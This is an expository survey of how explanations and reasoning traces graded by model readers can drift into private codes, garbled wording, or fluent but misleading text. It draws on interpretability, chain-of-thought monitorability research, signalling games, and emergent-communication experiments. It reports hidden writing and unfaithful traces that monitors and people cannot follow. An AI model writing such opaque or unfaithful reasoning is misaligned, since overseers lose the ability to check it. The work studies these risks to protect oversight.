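# Explanations written for an AI reader and explanations written for a human reader

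## How explanations come to be written for a model reader

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its builders can inspect every number inside it and still not know why it continues a text one way rather than another. Interpretability research tries to find out why, and much of its output is written explanation, such as a phrase for what some part of the network responds to or a paragraph on why the model chose an answer. Language models now write many of these explanations, and often another model grades them. It is still unclear whether such grading pushes explanations toward wording that a model can use but people misunderstand or cannot understand at all.

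Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed a method that much later work has copied. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller model. A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs a number for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the number is high where the neuron is active. They gave GPT-4 a handful of passages that had made a given neuron most active, with the activity on each token marked from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. In a separate run, GPT-4 received only that description and some further text, and predicted the neuron's activity on each token. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

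*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second step. The description is "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications", and the text is "Submissions are due September 1st". The predicting model must assign a number to each fragment of that sentence. A sensible guess would be high around "due" and the date, and low on "are".

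It helps to keep the roles apart. The writer produces the explanation. The reader is whoever must use it, a person or a model, and the scorer is the reader whose performance decides how good the explanation counts as being. In the neuron case the scorer is a simulator, a model that reads an explanation and predicts what the explained system will do. Researchers who browse the descriptions afterwards are readers too, but their understanding does not enter the score. (That a model "reads" a text means only that the text is part of its input and affects its output.)

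Models took over the grading mostly because of cost. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons of this kind, and OpenAI said it automated the work because inspection by hand does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for about 4.6 cents each, or some $21,000 in total. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in July 2024 that models could interpret 1.5 million features (patterns of activity spread over many neurons) for $1,300 to $8,500, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. A person who spent five minutes on each feature would need 125,000 hours, or about sixty working years.

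Training is another reason to use a model as the reader. Improving a writer by rewarding its better attempts requires grading every one of thousands of attempts immediately, and a panel of people cannot work that fast.

The drawback is that the grade now depends on a second opaque model. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a high score may reflect a good description or merely the simulator's skill at matching patterns. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in the university course notes *Automated Interpretability*, also raise the concern of steganography (hidden writing), where a description might predict the neuron well in a way no person can interpret.

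### Features, reasoning traces and decisions

Neurons are only one of the things that people want explained, and the writer, reader and scorer differ from case to case.

A model's internal state at one point in its computation is a long list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. A neuron's activity is one entry in such a list. Single entries often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to describe features, which a second network called a sparse autoencoder separates out of the activation. Others ask for a paragraph about the whole activation. In all of these cases, a model writes the explanation and a model usually scores it. The work is done for a researcher or an auditor, who reads the text at the end, if anyone does. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) covers too many features for anyone to read every explanation.

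Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, came about differently. A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a document about one such model, attributes this habit to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, some procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Nobody asked for the trace as an explanation, though it looks like one to a person who reads it. Its main reader is the model that writes it, because each new token depends on the earlier ones and the trace serves as working memory for chains of steps too long to fit into a single pass through the network.

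The wording of a reasoning trace depends on what developers reward during training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually reward only the final answer, so training changes the trace only in ways that help the model reach a rewarded answer. The scorer, often a program that checks whether the answer is right, doesn't use the trace. Earlier training, the paper notes, relied almost entirely on data that people had written or judged. OpenAI states that it aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, though it disclosed in 2026 that it had graded some by accident.

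Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct ways that training can shape the trace. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training the answer to score well with a grader may also change the style of the trace, even when only the final answer is meant to be rewarded.

People read traces to check a model's reasoning or to catch misbehaviour, and Hase and Potts (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that model monitors now read them too. Few people outside the companies that develop the models can read the traces. Davies and Bearman (2026) ask developers in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* to give qualified third parties access to raw traces, and find only limited precedents for doing so.

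Explanations of decisions are the oldest of the three and the closest to everyday use. They are intended for users who want to know why a model labeled a document or recommended a course of action. The model itself may write a justification in free text, or a separate method may list the words or concepts that most influenced the decision. The usual test is simulatability, which Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, define as the degree to which explanations help a simulator predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Early studies used people as simulators, which was expensive, and later ones use language models instead.

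*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives the prediction task to both human users and model judges. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a small predictor as its scorer. The predictor is fitted to about 21,000 human decisions and estimates what a person would decide after reading a given text and explanation. It imitates human readers, whereas an ordinary simulator only replaces them. It is unclear how well the imitation holds for wording that no person in the data saw.

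### Four levels of pressure

A model's grade can do very different amounts of work, and much confusion comes from treating it as one thing.

At the lowest level, a model only scores finished explanations, and the writer's weights don't change. In EleutherAI's "detection" test, for example, the scorer is given a description and a mix of passages and has to pick out the passages that make the feature active. The scores still influence how explanations are written, because researchers prefer the prompts and methods that score well, but this influence is slow and passes through people who can look at the text.

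The second level of pressure is to keep the best of several explanations. Choi and colleagues had a model write 50 descriptions of each neuron in a sample and kept the one with the highest simulator score. Selection can only pick from what the model already produces, so a strange string that it would write once in a million attempts is very unlikely to appear among the 50. Choi and colleagues then trained a new model on the winning descriptions, which goes further than selection because the model itself learns to write descriptions that score well.

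At the third level the writer trains, perhaps for many rounds, against a reader that stays fixed. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a description writer on preferred and rejected descriptions, ranked by how strongly the texts that go with each one activate the feature. The fixed scorer here is a measurement on the explained model rather than a simulator. Hase and Potts apply the idea to reasoning traces. They plant a cue in a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and a separate simulator reads the resulting trace and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. Traces that allow a correct prediction become positive training examples, and misleading ones become negative examples. This kind of training can move a writer a long way toward whatever its particular reader responds to, including that reader's quirks. But the reader keeps the associations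 it formed on ordinary text, so the writer gets no reward for a word that has no meaning to the reader.

That last safeguard is lost at the fourth level, where the writer and reader train together. The main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA) from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). A verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The reward is how close the second activation is to the first, and it includes no term for readability. If the writer starts using a word in a new sense, the reader can learn that sense during training. In this process, called co-adaptation, the pair settles on conventions that outsiders don't know. An independent reader, one that had no part in the writer's training, is the natural way to check for co-adaptation.

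Developers typically use a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself during training. At each token, the penalty compares the probabilities the two versions assign to possible next tokens and reduces the reward in proportion to the difference. Garbled text is improbable under the earlier version, so it incurs a large penalty. The penalty probably preserves wording better than meaning, though, because a fluent sentence can incur little penalty even as the reader comes to interpret it in a new way.

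Reasoning traces fit this ladder awkwardly when training rewards only the final answer. Such training does not score the traces as explanations, which would put them below the first level. But the same network writes and reads them, so every training update changes both writer and reader, which is the clearest case of the fourth level. Korbak and colleagues attribute the current readability of traces largely to the habit of using natural language that models acquire from their initial training on human text. That habit does constrain the traces, but a reward for the final answer alone does not reinforce it.

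### Four outcomes

Legibility is how well a particular reader can follow a text, so that reader always needs to be specified. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure legibility for a human user. Their scale runs from 0, for gibberish or a foreign language, to 4, for text that is easy to follow, and a trace full of mistakes can still score 4. They leave open the possibility that a model monitor could follow text that people cannot. In practice a model assigns the scores, as is usual when checking whether people can read a trace, and Davies and Bearman want such graders calibrated against human ratings.

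An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process it claims to describe. If a model picks answer B because the prompt credits B to a professor, then writes a clear argument from chemistry, its trace is legible but unfaithful. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. Scores based on prediction are a substitute, but they only measure how well one reader did with the text, which could still be untrue or illegible to everyone else.

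Separating these three properties lets us distinguish four outcomes when a model grades descriptions. The descriptions below are invented and all describe the same neuron, which is active on submission deadlines.

| Outcome | Invented description | What a person takes from it | What the model reader does with it | Language drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable to humans | "due//by dt 1st sbm >> trm" | Next to nothing | Predicts activity on deadlines | Yes, in wording |
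| Fluent but misread | "Closing times" | Shop and museum hours | Predicts activity on deadlines | Yes, in meaning, if training opened the gap |
| Fluent and false, yet useful to the model | "Names of Roman emperors" | That Nero and Trajan excite the neuron | Predicts activity on deadlines, because training has tied the phrase to them | Yes, in meaning |
| Better for both readers | "Dates by which someone must hand something in", in place of "words about time" | Deadlines | Predicts activity on deadlines, and better than from the old wording | No |

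The two middle cases are easy to confuse because both can mislead a person. They differ in whether the wording has an ordinary sense that is true of the neuron. "Closing times" has one, and someone with a few example passages would probably find it. "Roman emperors" does not. It is private code, which is wording that is false or empty in plain English but that a co-adapted reader relies on. A plain mistake, by contrast, helps neither reader, and a good scorer should mark it down.

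Language drift is a shift in a model's wording or word meanings away from ordinary human language during training. The fourth outcome, which people who train explanation writers hope for, changes the wording but is not drift by this definition. Unclear explanations do not always come from drift either, because a writer that has had no training against a scorer can be vague or garbled from the start. Selection among several attempts is a borderline case, since the writer has not changed but the published text may look just as if the writer had drifted.

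Davies and Bearman call drift in wording a surface-visible failure, because anyone who opens the trace can see that the text is odd, even if the extent of the drift is hard to measure. Readers can miss drift in meaning on a quick look, so finding it takes a test, such as asking people to predict something from the text or comparing its claims with known facts. The comparison is fairly simple for a neuron, since researchers can show the network some emperors and see whether the neuron responds. It is harder for a description of a whole internal state. If the text under analysis is a baking recipe and the description mentions dogs, the claim looks wrong, but dogs might conceivably play some part in the computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls such claims "implausible" rather than "false".

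## What theory predicts about text rewarded by a model reader

The relevant theory comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who tried in *Convention* (1969) to explain how words could acquire agreed meanings when nobody could have used words to make the agreement. He argued that a convention solves a recurring coordination problem. American drivers keep right because other drivers do, and keeping left would have worked just as well. His full definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), counts a regularity as a convention only if some rival regularity could have served the same purpose. Lewis thought the use of a language fits this definition. A Welshman speaks Welsh because his neighbours do, and if he slept for twenty years while they switched to another language, he would wake up wanting to learn it.

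Lewis also turned the idea into a game. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both get a reward if the act suits the state, and otherwise neither does. The sender corresponds to the writer of an explanation and the receiver to its reader.

### Six codes with the same reward

Suppose a network has three neurons, one active on deadlines, one on city names and one on Roman emperors. In each round, the writer is shown one of these neurons at random and sends the reader one of three words, and the reader must name the neuron. The three words can be assigned one to one to the three neurons in six ways.

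| Word for the deadline neuron | Word for the city neuron | Word for the emperor neuron | Reader trained on this code | Reader who knows only English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deadlines" | "cities" | "emperors" | 3 of 3 right | 3 of 3 right |
| "deadlines" | "emperors" | "cities" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "emperors" | "cities" | "deadlines" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "cities" | "deadlines" | "emperors" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
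| "cities" | "emperors" | "deadlines" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| "emperors" | "deadlines" | "cities" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All six codes earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't favour the English one. Averaged over the six, the English reader is right a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. With ten neurons and ten words there are more than 3.6 million such codes. The reward does discourage using the same word for different neurons, because if the writer uses "cities" for two of them, even the best reader is right only two times in three. So the writer must distinguish whatever the task requires, but it can use any words to do so. The task requires fewer distinctions when the reader picks from a short list than when it must rebuild the state from nothing.

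Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied two players who both learn from scratch, making each choice with probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far. They proved that every one-to-one code emerges with positive probability, as do some flawed codes, such as one that uses a single word for two states and two words for the third. In Barrett's simulations, 9.6% of runs with three states and three words failed to reach a perfect code, as did 59.4% of runs with eight of each.

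Language models start with English, but that may not be enough to keep them using words in their ordinary sense. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) examines a game with two messages, "push red" and "push blue", and a reader that starts out leaning toward their ordinary meanings. From some starting points, the writer and reader still end up with the two meanings swapped.

A writer and a reader that learn together can settle on a code that reverses the English meanings of two words. Let *p* be the probability that the writer uses the English word for the state and *q* the probability that the reader takes the word in its English sense. With two equally likely states, the expected reward is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when both probabilities are 1 or both are 0. Suppose the reader leans toward English (*q* = 0.6) and the writer mostly doesn't use it (*p*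 = 0.1). The reward then rises at a rate of 0.8 as *q* falls and 0.2 as *p* rises. If both learn at the same speed, the reader abandons English before the writer adopts it, and the pair ends up with the reversed code. In this simple model, the pair settles on English whenever *p* + *q* starts above 1.

The calculation is mildly reassuring for common words. Two pretrained models start with *p* and *q* near 1, where a change by either one alone lowers the reward, so English is a stable convention for them, as it is for people. The convention should be less stable for things that have no settled English name, which probably include many of the patterns inside a neural network.

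How fast the reader learns also matters. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Emergent Communication* that the loss in such games splits into two parts. If the reward is the log of the probability that the reader gives to the true state, the first part is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal reader who knew the writer's code perfectly. It is zero for all six codes in the table. The second part is the gap between the actual reader's beliefs and those of the ideal reader. A fixed English reader makes this gap large for every code but the first, which pushes the writer toward English. A reader that relearns the code after every change by the writer closes the gap, so the writer is rewarded only for being unambiguous, whatever the code.

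### Information that depends on the reader

Ordinary information theory cannot distinguish the six codes, because it measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could work out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because such a reader could decrypt them, but they contain almost none for a reader without that power.

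Their definition therefore starts from a class of readers, V. Each reader in the class is a rule that turns a text X into probabilities for the possible answers to a question Y. Log loss measures how badly a prediction went, and equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in V can reach without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. Usable information is the difference:

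I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as Shannon's quantity. If V is narrower, the same text can contain a lot of usable information for one class of readers and none for another. Decrypting a message raises its usable information, although in Shannon's theory no processing of a text can add information to it.

A coded message that settles a yes/no question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of information, the unit used when logarithms are taken to base 2.

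| Reader | Probability given to the right answer | Log loss (bits) | Gain from the message (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before the message | 50% | 1 | |
| A model that decodes it | 100% | 0 | +1 |
| A person who cannot read it | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| A person who misreads it | 10% | 3.32 | −2.32 |

If the writer's reward is the model's score, it is the same in every row that follows the decoding, even though the two people end up in very different positions. The person who sees gibberish is no worse off than before and knows to look elsewhere. The person who misreads a fluent sentence becomes 90% confident in the wrong answer and loses more than twice as many bits as a perfect message could have given. At 99% confidence, the loss would be 5.64 bits.

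Occasional misreadings can therefore cancel the benefit of many good explanations. Under log loss, a reader who is always 90% confident after reading an explanation gains 0.85 bits from each correct reading and loses 2.32 from each misreading. Once misreadings exceed about 27%, this reader would predict better by ignoring the explanations. The threshold is this low because log loss penalizes misplaced confidence heavily, and it would be 50% if only the number of right answers mattered. Log loss is probably the closer fit for an auditor who approves a system because of a confident misreading.

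Xu and colleagues' measure does not capture this harm, by design. They require that any reader in the class be free to ignore the text, a condition they call optional ignorance. The definition also takes the best reader in the class, so the score can never fall below zero, and a text that people misread scores zero, the same as a text they cannot read. A misread text can even score high. Suppose V also includes someone who has learned that "yes" means "no" in this code. That person is now the best reader, so the message counts as usable for the whole class, although everyone else gets it wrong.

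*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates a pointwise version of the measure, which gives a value to each case. The value is negative when the reader would have predicted better without the text, which helps detect isolated misreadings. But the values are still calculated from the best reader in the class, and their average over all cases is the ordinary measure. To detect systematic misreading, one has to measure the loss of actual people's predictions without the text and subtract the loss of their predictions with it.

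### Three theorems about drift in reasoning traces

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a formal treatment of reasoning traces under reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and does not score the trace. The paper compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples that include a trace.

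They define drift through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty. Let P(· | x) be the probabilities with which people would write each possible pair of trace and answer to a prompt x, and π(· | x) the model's probabilities for the same pairs. Then

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

For each pair that people would write, this measure takes the logarithm of how many times less likely the model is to write it than people are, then averages over pairs and prompts. Nobody can compute P, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as a fixed unknown.

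This quantity differs from what a reader would call drift. It measures how much human text the model has stopped producing, and barely depends on how strange the new text is. If people solve a sum in two ways equally often, and a model uses the first way all but once in a million times, its drift is about 9 bits, even though every trace is clear. A model that writes just as people do nine times out of ten and produces gibberish the tenth time has a drift of only about 0.15 bits.

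Theorem 1 is that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. For any starting model and any amount of drift, there is a sequence of models that ends up beyond that amount without reward ever falling from one model to the next. The proof constructs such a sequence by mixing the starting model with a second model, which always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the most likely correct answer. The second model's share of the mixture steadily increases, and reward never falls as it does.

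This shows only that the reward allows drift, and Sullivan and Koller are clear that RLVR does not cause drift by itself. A "training run" in the proof is any sequence of models whose reward never decreases, whether or not a training algorithm would ever follow it. The second model in the mixture also gets the answer right whatever its trace contains. Real models often need their traces to reach the answer, so they would earn less reward if they couldn't use those traces. The traces could still be useless to everyone else.

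**Theorem 2** is that supervised fine-tuning does limit how far a model can drift from human language. Training lowers the model's loss on a fixed set of examples, so the model cannot make those examples very improbable, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language. The limit is finite but may be very large if the examples are odd, and a particular supervised run can drift further than a particular RLVR run. The limit no longer applies once reinforcement learning replaces supervised training.

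By Theorem 3, loosening any cap on drift raises the maximum possible reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot limit drift without giving up some performance, and suggest that keeping traces monitorable may also require giving up some performance.

The proof depends on the answers. The best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, so it gives every other answer zero probability. People sometimes give those other answers, which makes the drift infinite. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model's traces for each answer are exactly what people who gave that answer would write. If the model errs once in a thousand attempts, its drift is about 0.5 bits. If it errs once in a million, its drift is about 1.5 bits. Drift triples because the model makes fewer human mistakes, but its traces are no harder to read. Sullivan and Koller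 concede that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem. So the theorem does not prove that better performance requires unreadable traces.

Another of their arguments concerns difficult tasks, where people mostly fail. On these tasks, the human distribution consists largely of wrong traces followed by wrong answers. A model that gets the answers right must either drift from the wording of those traces or keep writing them, pairing faulty reasoning with correct conclusions. In the second case, they argue, the words of the trace must have changed their meaning for the model.

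The argument seems to show that traces have to change on hard tasks, but not that they have to become illegible. It leaves out a third possibility, that the model could write traces that people would rarely produce but can follow perfectly well. Most people who can check a clever proof, for example, could not have found it. Such a trace counts as drift on the formal definition because it is improbable as human writing, but people can still read it, and its words keep their usual senses.

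Sullivan and Koller also do not establish how steeply reward rises as the cap loosens, which they expect to depend on the task. As support, they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that mixed English and Chinese in its traces. Penalizing the mixing made the traces more readable but reduced performance. In contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which deals with reasoning in Greek, cites a small model whose language lost its consistency when only accuracy was rewarded. Adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy.

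### The pull of the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model it started from. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left its scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to similar performance on the new tasks lowered them considerably. They attribute the difference to the fact that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, which it was already fairly likely to write.

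Their theory makes this precise for rewards of 0 or 1. If we discard a model's failed outputs and rescale the probabilities of the successes to sum to 1, we get the distribution closest to the original, in KL divergence, among those that always succeed. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the standard training method converges to the closest successful model in a convex family of models (one in which any mixture of two members is also a member). Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition exactly, so the result is an idealisation for them.

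The result matters for wording because discarding failures doesn't change the relative odds of two successful outputs. Suppose a starting model solves a problem in plain English on 40% of attempts and in garbled text on 1%, and fails otherwise. After ideal training it succeeds every time, and about 98% of its traces are in plain English. Plain English remains common because the starting model already used it in most of its successful attempts, even though the reward didn't favor it.

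Now suppose the problem is much harder, and the starting model solves it in plain English once in 10,000 attempts and in garbled text ten times in 10,000. The same procedure produces a model whose traces are about 91% garbled. Training would make the traces plainer if plain text succeeded more often, and the theory does not predict that garbled text will succeed more often. But the shift must be larger on the harder problem, because the KL divergence from the starting model to the nearest successful one depends only on how often the starting model succeeds. Here it rises from about 1.3 bits to 9.8.

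The two papers conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure KL divergence in opposite directions. Applying the discarding procedure to people's own answers to the question they get right 90% of the time gives a distribution only 0.15 bits from the original, measured in the direction Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem uses. Under Sullivan and Koller's definition, the drift is infinite, because the new distribution excludes the wrong answers that people sometimes give. A model can satisfy both theorems and still write ordinary prose.

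It is uncertain how far this conservatism extends. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown how it behaves at the scale of the largest models, and their benchmarks tested knowledge and skills, not whether people could follow the traces. Their theorem also assumes a fixed reward. When the reader learns alongside the writer, the reward for a given word changes as the reader does, so the closest successful model can change too.

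### When theory expects drift

Theory identifies conditions that make text written for a model reader more likely to drift, but it does not predict that all such text will. The most basic condition is that the reward does not depend on wording. When several codes get exactly the same reward, as in the game with three neurons, even a slight penalty for departing from English is enough to make English the best choice. The penalty has to be larger if a private code gets more reward because it is shorter or more precise, since it must then exceed that advantage.

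Co-adaptation removes the other constraint that keeps the writer using English, which is that the reader understands only English. It also makes human misreading a more natural outcome than gibberish. Every code in the table uses ordinary English words, and the five wrong ones would not look odd to a person.

Closeness to the starting model is a weaker guarantee when training is long. If developers train on one set of tasks after another, each stage begins where the last one ended, so small changes can add up to a large one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites reports of a gradual change of this kind, in which reasoning reverts to the model's dominant language as training progresses. The reasoning moves away from the language the developers asked for, though English speakers may find it easier to read.

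The remaining condition is that the task is new to the model. If the model can already sometimes solve it in plain English, training mostly makes those solutions more frequent. If it can't, training has to find behaviour that was rare or absent, and without a reward on wording, nothing keeps that behaviour in plain English. Sullivan and Koller propose this as the main cause of drift in reasoning traces, and their experiments on small models fit it. If they are right, the risk of drift would be greatest on the hardest problems, where people also most need a readable trace.

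## Experiments with agents that learn to communicate

Lewis's signalling game became a practical experiment once neural networks could play it with pictures. In the usual version, the referential game, the writer (often called the sender or speaker) sees a target image and sends a message. The reader sees the target among other images, called distractors, and both networks earn a reward if the reader picks out the target. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) lists several variants, including one in which the reader has to rebuild the target instead of choosing it, roughly as in a natural language autoencoder.

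These games suit the question because the reader is easy to replace. After training, researchers can give the same messages to a person or another independent reader and measure how much of the score remains.

### Starting from nothing

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on a question-and-answer version of the game. One network sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, such as a green dotted square. Each attribute has four possible values, so there are 64 possible objects. The other network can't see the object and has to report two of its attributes, say colour and style. It sends a symbol and gets one back, twice, before it answers. The symbols have no meaning at the start.

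The networks reached perfect scores on their training objects under every set of rules that Kottur and colleagues tried. When each network had 64 symbols, the answering network's replies mostly did not depend on the questions. Instead, its two replies together formed a code for the whole object. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both stood for the filled red triangle. This code had no entries for unfamiliar objects, and the pair got both attributes right for only 25.6% of new ones. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, exactly enough for one word per attribute and one per value. The networks still did not learn to use the symbols that way. The meaning of a reply depended on the task and the round, and accuracy on new objects was 38.5%.

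The networks developed a code simple enough to write on an index card only when the answering network had just four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. The questioning network sent "X" to ask for the colour and "Y" to ask for the shape, and the reply "1" meant blue after "X" and triangle after "Y". Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%. The reward was the same throughout, so these changes came from the limits on the channel. It was impossible to tell from a perfect training score whether the networks were using such a simple code.

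Symbols can also be harder to label than they look. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which the writer sees photographs of two different things and sends one of 100 symbols to tell the reader which is the target. To check whether the symbols came to stand for concepts such as "beaver", Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of photographs was inside the writer, inside the reader, and in the image data that both received. The similarities inside the writer and the reader correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98) but only weakly with those in the image data (0.33). For example, two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the data but −0.27 inside the writer, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the data but 0.94 inside the writer.

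Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The reader still picked the right noise pattern 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Networks trained on a harder version of the game, where writer and reader saw different photographs of the same kind of thing, were right 87% of the time. They conclude that the symbols expressed some comparison of low-level image properties and had little to do with the objects in the photographs. A researcher who labelled each symbol by looking at the photographs that triggered it might well have found a plausible label.

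### Starting from English

Networks that start without English show what kind of code develops when only the reward shapes it. Training an explanation writer is more like taking a network that already writes English and training it on success at some task.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 bargaining conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that each valued differently. They trained a network to imitate these people, then had it improve by bargaining with a copy of itself. They kept the copy fixed because updating both networks "led to divergence from human language", though the paper gives no figures or examples for those runs. They also made one update on the human conversations after every four on the reward. With both precautions, the network's language stayed close to English. Its perplexity, which measures how badly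 a model predicts human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

Even so, the network adapted to quirks of its fixed partner. One version, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message, often began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, such openings usually come at the end, and the other side rarely keeps bargaining. The tactic therefore looked good in simulation, but it frustrated people. The phrases were still ordinary English, but the network used them differently because of how one particular reader responded to them. This version reached a deal in 94.4% of conversations with the imitation network and only 57.2% with people, though its habit of repeating the same demand also contributed to the gap.

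In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained both networks. Their writer translates French captions into English, and their reader translates the English into German. Both networks had already learned ordinary translation. The writer's reward is the log probability that the reader assigns to the correct German sentence, so it does not require the intermediate text to remain English. Lee and colleagues measured the result with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

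| What trained | English text (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, after ordinary translation training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reader only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, English must match a photograph | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, English must be probable text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both constraints | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without a constraint, the German translation score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. A sentence about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table" in English, yet the German translation correctly mentioned an older man. In one run, the writer used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions about children, although nothing in the training data linked the two words. "A punk sitting sitting on on a broken" was translated into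 flawless German about a child sitting on a rock. This is the same kind of private code as "Roman emperors", but here the garbled sentence around it would warn a human reader.

The second row of the table shows that training the reader alone, with the English unchanged, produced about 6 of the 8 points gained in German. Letting the English drift added little, and the constrained systems did better in both languages. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's theorem that looser limits on drift raise the maximum possible reward, because a training run may fall far short of that maximum. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by restricting the systems to a narrower, more stable range of codes.

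The first constraint adds to the reward the log probability of the English under a separate language model, which penalizes garbled text. The second uses a network that matches captions to photographs, and penalizes English that doesn't fit the picture. With the language model alone, the text was slightly more probable than with both constraints, but it matched the reference translation less well. In one example, the English still mentioned an old man's jacket but no longer said it was black. Lee and colleagues saw fewer swapped meanings like "punk" under the language-model constraint, but they only disappeared once the photographs were added. This fits the suspicion that a penalty on improbable wording protects wording better than meaning.

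No person read these messages, however, and BLEU counts a good paraphrase as a loss.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested human readers. They used cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with captions that people had written. The writer describes one of two similar scenes, and the reader picks the scene being described, so a guess is right 50% of the time. The researchers collected 400 human choices for each writer.

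| Writer | Reader trained with it | Human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Imitates human captions, no training on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Then trains on the game, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Then trains on the game, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Trains on captions and the game together | 94% | 71% |
| Captioner stays frozen; the game trains only a choice among 20 of its captions | 92% | 81% |
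| As above, but the choice uses a learned prediction of the reader's pick | 83% | 86% |

We can infer very little about the human reader's score from the trained reader's score. The highest-scoring pair of writer and trained reader in the table used messages that were useless to people, and the writer that helped people most had one of the lower scores with its own reader.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways messages can drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. They measure it by the log probability that a separate language model assigns to the message. This averaged about −9 for the plain captioner and −442 for the writer trained without a KL penalty, which produced strings like "camping camping". Semantic drift means that the words no longer fit the picture. One writer used "tree" for the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree". They measure semantic drift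 by the message's log probability under a model that is also given the target image, and by how many words and three-word sequences the message shares with human captions of the scene.

The KL penalty almost eliminated structural drift, bringing the log probability back to about −12. But people's accuracy rose only from 62% to 69%, well below the 78% they had reached before the writer trained on the game. One of the penalized writer's messages, "mike is sitting on the tent", was in good English but described the picture incorrectly.

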